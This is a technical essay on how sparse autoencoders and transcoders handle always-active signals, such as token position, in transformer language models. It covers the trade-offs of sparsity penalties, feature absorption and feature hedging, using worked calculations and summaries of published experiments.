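# Always-Active Circuits in Transformers and the Limits of Sparse Decomposition

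## What sparse decomposition assumes, and what it means for a circuit to be always active

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes on a given text, but the numbers come without labels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and how the network turns one set into the next. Since 2023, one of their main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each internal state of the transformer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each direction represents something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

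Sparse decomposition assumes that any one piece of text involves only a small share of what the model can represent. This holds for the Golden Gate Bridge, which most texts never mention, but not for a word's position in the text, because every word has one. Some of what a transformer computes is like position in that it applies to nearly all text, and it is not obvious how well sparse tools handle that part. The tools are still widely used. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides them layer by layer for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

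### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

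Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, and copies in information according to those weights. The heads of one layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the result through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector scaled by what comes out. For one token, leaving out the attention heads' dependence on earlier tokens, a layer computes

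$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out some identifiable piece of the computation.

Neurons are usually a poor unit for describing circuits. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are properties or variables that the model itself represents. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

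A model may have far more features than dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the storage of extra features along these slightly overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this trade-off in very small networks, including one that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the network began to store more than two, because features that are seldom active together seldom interfere.

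This result is the main theoretical reason to expect a sparse code inside a language model, but it concerns features that are usually off. When features were dense, the toy network had no superposition to undo.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues wrote an activation $x$ as a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights would fit any given $x$. What makes the problem solvable is the further demand that almost all the weights be zero. The case for that demand in 2023 was partly theoretical and partly a generalisation from the handful of language-model features then known, most of which did seem to be rare. The experiment itself was small by present standards. It used a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and 8 billion recorded activations,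 and the dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions. Researchers now apply SAEs to the residual streams of full-sized models, but the equations have hardly changed:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It produces a long list $f(x)$ of non-negative numbers, one for each latent, which is the name for a single learned unit of the SAE. A latent may or may not match a feature of the model. The second equation is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), adds the results up, and adds a bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ that is the same for every input. Training adjusts all of this to minimise

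$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

The 2023 SAEs used an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values, together with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. L1 is easy to train with because it changes smoothly, but it penalises the size of an activation as well as its presence. Suppose a latent with a direction of length one has to reproduce a component of size $a$. The value that minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent always comes out too small by the same amount, an error known as shrinkage. Training could also lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, by making every latent's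 value tiny and every decoder direction correspondingly long, so designers have to fix the length of the directions or include it in the penalty.

TopK avoids both problems. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a version trained at OpenAI, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity term. L0, the average number of latents active per token, is $k$, which the designer picks in advance.

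A third rule, JumpReLU, gives every latent its own threshold $\theta$. Below the threshold the latent outputs zero, and above it the value passes through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) paired this with a penalty on the number of active latents. That number has no useful gradient, because moving a threshold slightly doesn't change it on most inputs. But the loss averaged over many inputs does change smoothly, and the method estimates that change from the activations close to the threshold. Training pushes each threshold towards the point where the reduction in reconstruction error from firing equals the penalty $\lambda$.

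L1 penalizes latents in proportion to their activation, JumpReLU adds a fixed penalty for each active latent, and TopK keeps only a fixed number of latents, those with the largest activations. The decoder bias contributes to every reconstruction, but none of these methods penalizes it or counts it toward the limit.

An SAE reconstructs the activation it is given, while a transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Both use a wide list of latents that are mostly zero. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) trains transcoders with the loss $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2$ plus an L1 penalty. A transcoder therefore stands in for a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes what a state contains, and this makes circuits easier to trace with transcoders. The direct influence of one transcoder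 latent on a later one is the earlier latent's value on the current input, multiplied by a number that depends only on the weights and so is the same for every input. SAE latents on either side of an MLP have no such fixed connection, because the neurons between them respond differently from one input to the next.

### Three meanings of "always active"

We use position as a running example. GPT-2 small, a much-studied early language model, adds a learned position vector to every token's embedding. In a simplified version, position is represented by a single direction $d$ in the residual stream, with a coefficient of 1 at the first token, 2 at the second, and so on up to 100 in a text of 100 tokens. Information about position is then present at every token, but "always active" could mean three different things here.

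One is a constant offset. The average coefficient over the text is 50.5, so every state can be treated as containing $50.5\,d$ plus or minus some amount. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) makes this split on real models. It uses averages over many texts to separate each hidden state into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content, then divides the positional part into a mean vector, which is the same at every position, and a remainder that varies. An SAE can easily store the mean vector in its decoder bias. The 2023 design tied the input and output biases together, which had the same effect as subtracting one fixed vector from every activation before doing anything else. An offset contains no information about the particular input, although later layers may well have come to depend on it.

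Removing the offset leaves a varying signal, whose coefficient in the example runs from −49.5 to +49.5 and is not zero at any token. A bias can't store this signal because it differs from token to token, so an SAE has to use latents to represent it at every token or leave it in the reconstruction error. Real models do seem to have such signals. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) identifies position latents in Gemma 2 2B and argues that position is always relevant to predicting the next token.

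In the last sense, which concerns mechanisms, an always-active circuit is a set of connected components whose computation the model uses on all or nearly all inputs. A standard transformer runs all its heads and MLP weights on every token, so a circuit counts as always active only if removing it would make a difference on nearly all inputs. For example, an attention head might always attend to the token just before the current one. In a model like GPT-2, the head needs the position signal to find that token, and it performs the same operation everywhere, but its output depends on what the preceding token contains. An SAE applied to that output could have only latents that rarely fire, such as one for when the previous word was "Golden", even though the model uses the head on every token.

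### Firing rate, variance explained and functional role

Researchers can use several measurements to check whether an SAE has captured one of these things, but they measure different properties.

Firing rate, or density, is the share of tokens on which a latent is active. Sun and colleagues count a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that dense latents make up under 0.06% of an SAE with about 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80. These few latents still account for a good part of L0, the average number of latents active per token, because L0 is the sum of all the firing rates. For example, 80 latents that each fire on 10% of tokens add eight to L0, as much as 8,000 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand.

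Firing rate is a property of a latent, not of the signal it represents. In the 100-token example, an SAE with no bias along $d$ could represent position with one latent that fires on every token. With a bias at the average, it could use two latents that point in opposite directions and each fire on half the tokens. Real dictionaries can split the signal among many more latents. An informal research note from 2024, *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, examined a dictionary of 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small, built from texts of 128 tokens. About 50 of the latents tracked position, and most of them covered a range of neighbouring positions, whose vectors are very similar in that model. If 50 latents divided 128 positions evenly and without overlap, each would fire on about 2% of tokens. A search for dense latents would then miss a signal that is present on every token.

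Variance explained measures how well the SAE reproduces the activations as a whole. The usual baseline, which Gao and colleagues also use, is the squared error from always predicting the average activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's squared error divided by this baseline. A constant offset contributes nothing to the score, however large it is, because the average already includes it, but a varying signal can dominate the score. The position coefficients in the example have a variance of about 833. Suppose the same states also contain 100 independent features, each along its own perpendicular direction, with a strength of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero otherwise. Together these features have a variance of 99, so a dictionary that reproduced position perfectly and missed all 100 features would still explain 89% of the variance.

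A component's functional role is what it contributes to the model's computation. To establish it, researchers intervene by changing or removing the component and observing what happens downstream. The role can differ sharply from what the firing pattern suggests. Sun and colleagues found dense latents whose activity on text made little sense to a reader, then removed some of them and showed that they affect how spread out the model's predictions are.

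The corresponding test for a whole dictionary is to run the model on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation. Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. The reconstruction preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, on a scale where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%. But the resulting predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The 98.2% figure is high largely because setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage.

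Tests of function can also miss components that are always active. Many circuit studies compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one and score each latent by how much it contributes to the difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies this method to 425,984 SAE latents across the 26 layers of a Gemma model, and a latent can get a nonzero score only if its activation differs between the two prompts. If the prompts are the same length, a latent that tracks only distance from the start of the text has the same activation in both, so it scores zero even if the model could not do the task without it.

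To isolate something always active, a method would have to give it its own latent or small group of latents, whose values follow the signal and whose removal disables that function and little else. Whether a method that rewards sparsity can do this depends on what is always active. The decoder bias can largely account for a constant offset. A varying signal is harder to isolate, since training might give it its own latent, spread it over dozens, or leave it in the reconstruction error. For a mechanism, it is unclear whether a list of active latents is even the right place to look.

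## The mathematical case: capacity, cost per firing and signals that cannot be told apart

We can work out some of the difficulty with always-active signals mathematically, without training an SAE. Such a signal uses some of the model's capacity, and a sparse dictionary that represents it incurs a sparsity penalty on every token. Under some conditions, the activations don't contain enough information to recover the signal's direction. Calculations without a citation are our own.

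### Room inside the model

Suppose a model stores $n$ features along random directions of length one in $d$ dimensions. Each feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, independently of the others. When it is active, its strength varies around zero with a mean square of 1. (A feature of constant strength would only be an offset.) To read feature $i$, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction:

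$$d_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of the feature and the sum is interference from all the others. The dot product of two random directions averages zero and has a mean square of $1/d$, so each of the other $n-1$ features adds $p/d$ to the variance of the interference. The total is

$$\frac{(n-1)\,p}{d} \approx \frac{np}{d}.$$

When $d = 1{,}000$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.01$, about 100 features are active at a time and the variance is 0.1. The typical error is about 0.32, compared with a feature strength of about 1, so the signal is noisy but usable. If $p$ rises to 1, the variance is 10 and the typical error is 3.2, about three times the feature's strength.

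Choosing the directions more carefully reduces the variances only slightly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses a closely related formula that replaces $1/d$ with the smallest average squared overlap that $n$ directions can have in $d$ dimensions. With that value, our estimate becomes $p(n-d)/d$, so the two variances fall from 0.1 to 0.09 and from 10 to 9.

A better way of reading the features helps when they are rare. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, gives a lower bound on the number of dimensions needed. Elhage and colleagues apply it to their toy networks and find that this bound grows as $np\log(1/p)$, up to a constant factor. In the example with $p = 0.01$, the formula gives about 460, so 1,000 dimensions could be enough. At $p = 1$ there is no sparsity to exploit, and the method would have to recover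 10,000 independent values from 1,000 numbers.

Guo and colleagues found the same kind of limit in trained toy networks. They gave each network 10,000 statistically identical, equally important features, with 50 active on average, and varied its width. Narrow networks stored some features at full strength and almost entirely dropped the rest. A network stored every feature only above a critical width, which grows roughly as $E\log(n/E)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $E$ is the average number active. The theory assumes that $E$ is much smaller than $n$, so it doesn't describe a model in which every feature is always active. But when Guo and colleagues let some features fire more often than others, the frequent ones were more likely to get a direction and took up more of the space. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports the same tendency in toy models with 1,000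 features.

To see why frequency matters, consider the loss of a toy network without a ReLU, which Elhage and colleagues write, following earlier work on linear networks, as

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2 .$$

$W_i$ is the direction the network gives to feature $i$, and $I_i$ is the importance of that feature. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the loss from interference. Without a ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps. A ReLU at the output reduces the loss from interference, but only for features that are usually absent. When a feature is absent, the correct output is zero, so the ReLU can remove negative interference, and a slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too. If a feature is always present, the correct output is almost never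 zero, so there is nothing to clip, and the feature interferes with its neighbours on every input.

Elhage and colleagues show the effect in a network with five features and two dimensions. When every feature was active 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. When one feature fired more often, the other four moved away from it. When it fired about 40% as often as the others, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions and the network dropped the fifth feature.

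We can estimate when a feature should have its own dimension. Suppose the model with 10,000 features at $p = 0.01$ also has 12 signals that are active on every token, each with a mean square of 1. If these signals point in random directions, each adds 0.001 to the interference on every other feature, and together they raise it from 0.1 to 0.112. If each has its own dimension, the rare features share the remaining 988 dimensions, and their interference rises only to about 0.101. By the same arithmetic, giving a feature its own dimension reduces interference once its firing rate exceeds roughly $np/d$, which is 10% here. This matches the usual cut-off for a dense latent only by coincidence. The estimate assumes that later layers read features with plain dot products, and an output ReLU would shift the threshold.

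So a model has room for a few dozen always-active signals, though not many thousands, and training favors keeping them apart from everything else. Each dimension may still hold a mix of features. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on three pairs of features, where the two features in each pair were always active on the same inputs. When the pairs were rare, the network stored all six features. As the pairs became more frequent, it merged the two features in each into a single direction, their principal component. All three pairs had merged once each was active on roughly a quarter to a half of inputs.

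### What a dictionary pays each time a latent fires

A signal with its own dimension should be easy to find, since little else overlaps with it. The obstacle is the way SAE training charges for latents. Take an SAE with an L0 penalty of weight $\lambda$ and a latent whose direction has length one. On some token, the other latents leave a component of size $a$ along that direction. Firing with the right value removes a squared error of $a^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so, as with the JumpReLU thresholds described earlier, it pays only where

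$$a^2 > \lambda .$$

The condition applies to each token separately, so it depends on a signal's strength on the tokens where it is present, not on its average strength. Compare two signals that both have a mean square of 1 over all tokens and contribute almost equally to the variance of the activations. The rare signal has a strength of 10 on 1% of tokens and is zero otherwise. The dense signal is always either $+1$ or $-1$. Let the penalty per firing be $\lambda = 4$. When the rare signal is present, a latent for it removes an error of 100 and adds a penalty of 4, so it clearly belongs in the dictionary. A latent for the dense signal would remove an error of 1 and add a penalty of 4 on every token, so it never fires and the whole signal remains in the reconstruction error.

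An L1 penalty has the same bias in a milder form. When the two signals have equal mean square, the penalty for representing the dense signal exactly is 10 times that for the rare one under L1, and 100 times under L0.

Most dense signals have a range of strengths, so some tokens may clear the threshold even if the typical token does not. For a signal with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, we can calculate how often a pair of latents would fire, one for positive values and one for negative, and how much of the signal they would reproduce. With $\lambda = 4$ the threshold is at $\pm 2$:

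| Variance of the signal | Tokens on which one of the pair fires | Share of the signal's variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 26% |
| 4 | 32% | 80% |
| 16 | 62% | 97% |
| 100 | 84% | 99.8% |

A penalty of this size would hardly affect a strong dense signal such as position in the earlier 100-token example, which had a variance of about 833. For the weak signal in the top row, 74% of the signal is left in the error, and each of its two latents fires on only 2.3% of tokens. A researcher could easily mistake these latents for features that mark unusual inputs. The penalty depends only on the size of a signal, but a small signal may still matter a great deal to later layers.

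A signal with no latent of its own can also leak into the latents of other features. Suppose that whenever a certain rare latent fires, the dense signal averages $m$ instead of zero. If training tilts the rare latent's direction so that it also contributes $m$ along the dense one, the squared error on those tokens falls by $m^2$ and L0 stays the same. (Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of the firing of a more general one, is another distortion that saves on L0.)

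In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) measured this incentive in a toy model with 50 known features, 11 of them active on average. They trained an SAE with an L0 of only 5, and it mixed correlated features, with the latents for the most frequent features affected most. Its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions with the same L0, so the wrong dictionary had the lower training loss. The most frequent feature fired on only about a third of inputs, so the result does not directly cover a signal that is always on.

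### The TopK budget

Under TopK, a latent that fires takes one of the $k$ slots from another latent, so the penalty for firing is whatever the displaced latent would have contributed. This penalty varies by token, and is high on tokens with a lot of content and low on the others.

Because latents can't be negative, a signal that varies around the decoder bias needs two opposite latents, like position in the earlier example. Only one of them fires at a time, so the signal occupies two places in the dictionary and one slot on every token. (Where a different bias lets one latent do the job, that latent still takes up a slot.)

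Twelve such signals need 24 latents, only 0.07% of a dictionary of 32,768. But if $k = 64$, they take up 12 of the 64 slots on every token, or 19% of the budget, and leave 52 for everything specific to the text. At $k = 32$, they would take up 37.5%. If the weakest of the 12 contributes less than the content latents it displaces, training will tend to drop it from those tokens, with the same result as under an L0 penalty.

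Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) point out that trained dictionaries often contain these opposing pairs. They use a variant called AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ latents with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative, so one latent can represent a signal in both directions. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the sets of active latents in SAEs trained from different random starts overlapped by an average of 63% with AbsTopK and 40% with TopK. Reconstruction error was slightly higher with AbsTopK. AbsTopK halves the number of dictionary entries that a signed signal needs, but the signal still takes one of the $k$ slots on every token.

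A designer could exempt the 12 signals from the sparsity limit by giving them a separate block of latents, but sparsity also makes the individual directions recoverable.

### When two signals can't be told apart

Theorems about sparse codes are the usual reason for trusting an SAE's code over others that would fit the same activation. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard version for a known dictionary. The spark of a dictionary is the size of the smallest set of its directions in which one is a combination of the others. If the spark is greater than $2m$, a code that uses at most $m$ directions is unique. Any $d+1$ directions in $d$ dimensions include one that is a combination of the others, so the spark is at most $d+1$ and the guarantee can hold only when at most $d/2$ directions are in use at once. For dictionaries learned from data, *On the uniqueness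 and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that the dictionary is typically unique when the codes are sparse, apart from the order and scale of its directions.

A few always-active latents can break the guarantees even if the SAE's L0 is low, because a learner identifies a direction by comparing inputs that use it with inputs that don't. Nelson and colleagues make this requirement explicit in a theorem about when two training runs must find nearly the same dictionary and codes. One of its assumptions is that two randomly chosen inputs sometimes have no active latents in common. This never happens if one latent is active on every input, so the theorem doesn't apply.

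Splitting the signal into two opposing latents avoids this problem but violates another condition. The latents active on two inputs, taken together, must have nearly independent directions, and two opposite directions cancel exactly. This guarantee therefore doesn't cover an always-active signal, though such a signal may still be identifiable.

For Gaussian signals we can go further and show that no amount of data would help. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent Gaussian signals, each with mean zero and variance 1, present on every token along perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length one. Choose any angle $\varphi$ and define a rotated pair of directions,

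$$u' = u\cos\varphi + v\sin\varphi, \qquad v' = -u\sin\varphi + v\cos\varphi,$$

with rotated signals

$$a' = a\cos\varphi + b\sin\varphi, \qquad b' = -a\sin\varphi + b\cos\varphi .$$

Multiplying out gives $au + bv = a'u' + b'v'$, so both descriptions produce the same activations. The new signals also have mean zero and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated signals that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so $a'$ and $b'$ have the same joint distribution as $a$ and $b$. Latents for the rotated pair would therefore fire as often as latents for the original pair, and with the same range of strengths. The average L0, the L1 penalty and the reconstruction error are unchanged, whatever threshold the latents use, so the SAE's training objective does not favor the true directions over any of the others.

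This matters when someone intervenes on the model. Suppose $a$ tracks position and $b$ tracks the model's confidence, and the SAE has learned the pair rotated by 45 degrees. Removing the latents for $u'$ leaves a component of $(a-b)/2$ along the position direction. Later layers would receive position at half strength, mixed with an equal amount of confidence, and the confidence signal would be damaged in the same way. A researcher could conclude that the model has one mechanism for both. The activations alone aren't enough to tell the two signals apart, but knowing the weights that write and read them might be.

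Elhage and colleagues mention the same ambiguity in their toy networks. When features were dense, they expected to see features with their own dimensions, but the original features were then indistinguishable from other directions.

Real signals need not be Gaussian, and when they aren't, independent component analysis (ICA) can sometimes separate them. A mixture of independent signals is generally closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves, so ICA searches for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian. It can recover the original signals, apart from their order, sign and scale, if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and there are no more signals than dimensions. The signals don't have to be zero most of the time. Independence is doubtful in a language model, because position and confidence, for example, may well be related.

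An SAE is trained for sparsity, a narrower criterion than ICA's, and for some always-active signals this favours mixtures over the original signals. Sparsity works as a criterion when signals are usually near zero with occasional large values, because mixing two such signals makes both latents fire more often. Position, however, has a flat distribution in texts of equal length, since every position is equally common. The sum of two flat signals, rescaled to the same variance, is near zero more often than either signal alone, so a latent for the sum can stay off more of the time. For two flat signals with variance 1 and $\lambda = 0.25$, we found that rotating the latents 45 degrees away from the original signals lowered the combined loss, error plus penalty, by about 7%.

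The preference is stronger when signals have only two values. If $a$ and $b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the true directions need two active latents on every token. A 45-degree rotation gives new signals proportional to $a+b$ and $a-b$, one of which is always zero. The SAE can then reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent, but each of its four latents represents a combination, such as "$a$ positive and $b$ negative". ICA could in principle find the original signals in this case, while the SAE's training objective would favor the combinations.

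### Do several independent mechanisms need exponentially many latents?

These combination latents are relevant to a stronger claim about mechanisms, which a critic of sparse methods made in an online discussion. The critic argued that an SAE cannot disentangle several attention heads with independent behaviours, because it would need exponentially many latents. A commenter on the forum post *do sparse autoencoders find true features* made a related point about dictionaries that split features as finely as possible.

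The heads of a layer add their outputs to the residual stream, so an SAE can represent each head's contribution separately. If a layer has 12 heads and each can produce one of 10 outputs, this takes 10 latents per head, or 120 in all, with 12 active on each token. The number of latents grows in proportion to the number of heads. Giving every combination of outputs its own latent would take $10^{12}$ latents, far more than any dictionary could hold. This exponential growth is a concern only if something later in the model computes a separate, unrelated result for every combination, and a network of limited size can do that for only a small share of them.

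What the critic's argument gets right is that sparsity encourages combinations even where a simple sum would do. The 12 two-way signals from the TopK example show how the exchange works, if we let each be $+1$ or $-1$ and keep the bias at the average. An SAE can represent them one at a time, or divide them into groups and give each combination within a group its own latent:

| Signals per group | Latents needed | Slots used on each token |
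|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 3 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 48 | 3 |
| 6 | 128 | 2 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1 |

Every row reconstructs the signals perfectly. Pairing them halves the number of slots without adding latents, and even the last row would fit into an eighth of a dictionary with 32,768 entries. Moving the bias to one of the two values would reduce the slots for separate latents to six on average, but pairs would then need only 4.5. So training could favor learning combinations even when the dictionary has plenty of room for the true signals. The reduction in slots comes with no error only for signals with a few fixed values. With graded signals, one latent per combination would leave some error, and only experiments can show how far training goes toward learning combinations.

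The same critic doubted that models use a sparse set of components. Every attention head in GPT-2 small might contribute to every output, and a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set would then produce a small circuit that misdescribes the model. Another participant replied that a layer can implement more computations than it has neurons, but that the known ways of doing this work only if few of those computations are in use on any one input.

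A further experiment by Elhage and colleagues is consistent with the reply. They trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always active, each neuron handled only one. Some neurons began to handle several features when features were active about 10% of the time, and every neuron handled many when features were active 0.1% of the time. The experiment tested one simple function in a small network, so it illustrates the constraint but does not prove that it applies to language models.

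The critic answered that "few" needs a number. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons but only 144 attention heads, 0.4% as many. Suppose it ran 100,000 computations, more than twice its neuron count, with 1% in use on a typical token. All 144 heads could be among the 1,000 in use every time, and the model would still be sparse in the sense the reply requires. Limits on computing in superposition therefore imply that most computations must be idle on any given input, but they allow a small core that is never idle.

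## Controlled experiments: planted features and changed sparsity budgets

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against. Researchers can instead build artificial activations from directions they chose, or change one training setting and hold the rest fixed. Experiments of both kinds show SAEs dropping and mixing features, much as the calculations above suggest. But none of them included a planted feature that is active on every input. The highest firing rate in the planted experiments below is 40%, so we can only infer what they mean for always-active signals.

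### How a general feature loses its latent

In absorption, latents for specific features take over the direction of a more general feature, and the general feature's own latent stops firing where it should. Suppose every input contains a general feature along direction $g$ and exactly one of many specific features, along directions $s_1, s_2, \dots$. All the directions are perpendicular and have length one, and every feature has strength 1 when present. There are then two ways to write an input exactly:

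$$x = 1\cdot g + 1\cdot s_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad x = 1\cdot(g + s_i).$$

Adding $g$ to the direction of every specific latent halves L0, from two active latents in the code on the left to one in the code on the right. Reconstruction is equally good, but the latent for $g$ never fires, even though $g$ is in every input. Storing $g$ in the decoder bias reduces L0 just as much without mixing $g$ into the specific latents.

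Now suppose the general feature's strength $a$ and the specific feature's strength $b$ vary independently, each with mean 1 and variance $v$. A latent along $g + s_i$ has to scale both parts by the same number. The best choice is $(a+b)/2$, which leaves a squared error of $(a-b)^2/2$, or $v$ on average. A separate latent for $g$, firing on every token, would remove that error but add $\lambda$ to the penalty, so absorption has the lower loss whenever $v < \lambda$. This is the per-firing penalty threshold from the previous section, with the signal's variance in place of its squared strength.

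Storing the average of $g$ in the bias also leaves an error of $v$ with one active latent, so an L0 penalty favors neither solution. The difference still matters to a researcher. After absorption, half the variance in each "specific" latent comes from the general feature, so removing the latent removes part of both the specific and general features. With the bias, the specific latents are accurate, but the dictionary doesn't capture the variation in $g$.

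In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for a general feature that is sometimes absent. On inputs that contain both this feature and a more specific one, the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1 as absorption goes from none to complete, while reconstruction stays perfect. Their proof lets the absorbing latent's direction grow to length $\sqrt{2}$ without adding to the penalty. If we hold directions at length one, absorption still lowers the penalty, but only to about 1.41.

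They also produced the effect deliberately in a toy model with four perpendicular features, one of which fired on 25% of inputs. When the features fired independently, a four-latent SAE recovered all of them. They then made a second feature, active on 5% of inputs, appear only alongside the frequent one. The frequent feature's latent stopped firing on exactly those inputs, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The frequent feature kept a latent because it still occurred without the other on 20% of inputs. An always-on feature that always occurs with a specific second feature would have no such inputs, so its latent could disappear entirely.

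When the strength of the frequent feature varied, its latent fired alongside the other one, but only as a correction. Its value was 0.22 when the feature's true strength was 1 and zero when the true strength was 0.75. A latent like this for an always-on signal would fire faintly when the signal was at its usual strength and not at all when the signal was weak.

### First letters in a language model

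To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of various words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, and found the SAE latent that best matched it. In one SAE at layer 3, the latent for S fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the S latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The effect vanished when the researchers took the probe's direction out of the latent before removing it.

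"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including TopK SAEs, and more of it in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Its count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. The result bears only indirectly on always-active features because, although every word in the test has a first letter, each of the 26 possible letters is absent from most words.

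The 2024 paper suggested remedies but didn't test them. One was to build on earlier work that trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE had split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German" and "starts with E". An always-on feature $g$ may be simpler to check for, because if every specific latent has absorbed $g$, then $g$ should stand out in the average of their decoder directions.

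Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, change the training objective instead. They arrange the latents in nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest group excludes most of the specific latents, so they can't represent the general direction there, and giving that direction a separate latent reduces the error on every input. This should help capture a varying always-on signal if it is strong enough to get a latent in that group. But a small group is in effect a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs have their own problem with correlated features.

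### Too few active latents, or too many

Feature hedging occurs when an SAE mixes correlated features because it has too few latents, or too few active at once, to represent them separately. As the previous section described, an SAE with too low an L0 reconstructed its inputs better than the true dictionary did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran a smaller experiment that shows which features end up mixed. They planted five features, each firing on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature, A, tended to fire together with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated to each other.

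The experiment used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so the average number kept per input (L0) can be a fraction. With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved away from the correct answer even when it started there. Feature A tended to occur with the other four features, and each of their latents picked up a component of A but none of one another. When A instead tended to be absent where the others were present, the component was negative.

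A signal that is correlated with many others is exposed to this because every one of those correlations gives training a free way to reproduce part of it. Take a signal with variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose that knowing which other latents are active is enough to predict a share $R^2$ of that variance. By tilting the directions of those latents, training can reproduce up to that share without activating anything extra. A separate latent that fires on every token then reduces the loss only if

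$$(1-R^2)\,\sigma^2 > \lambda .$$

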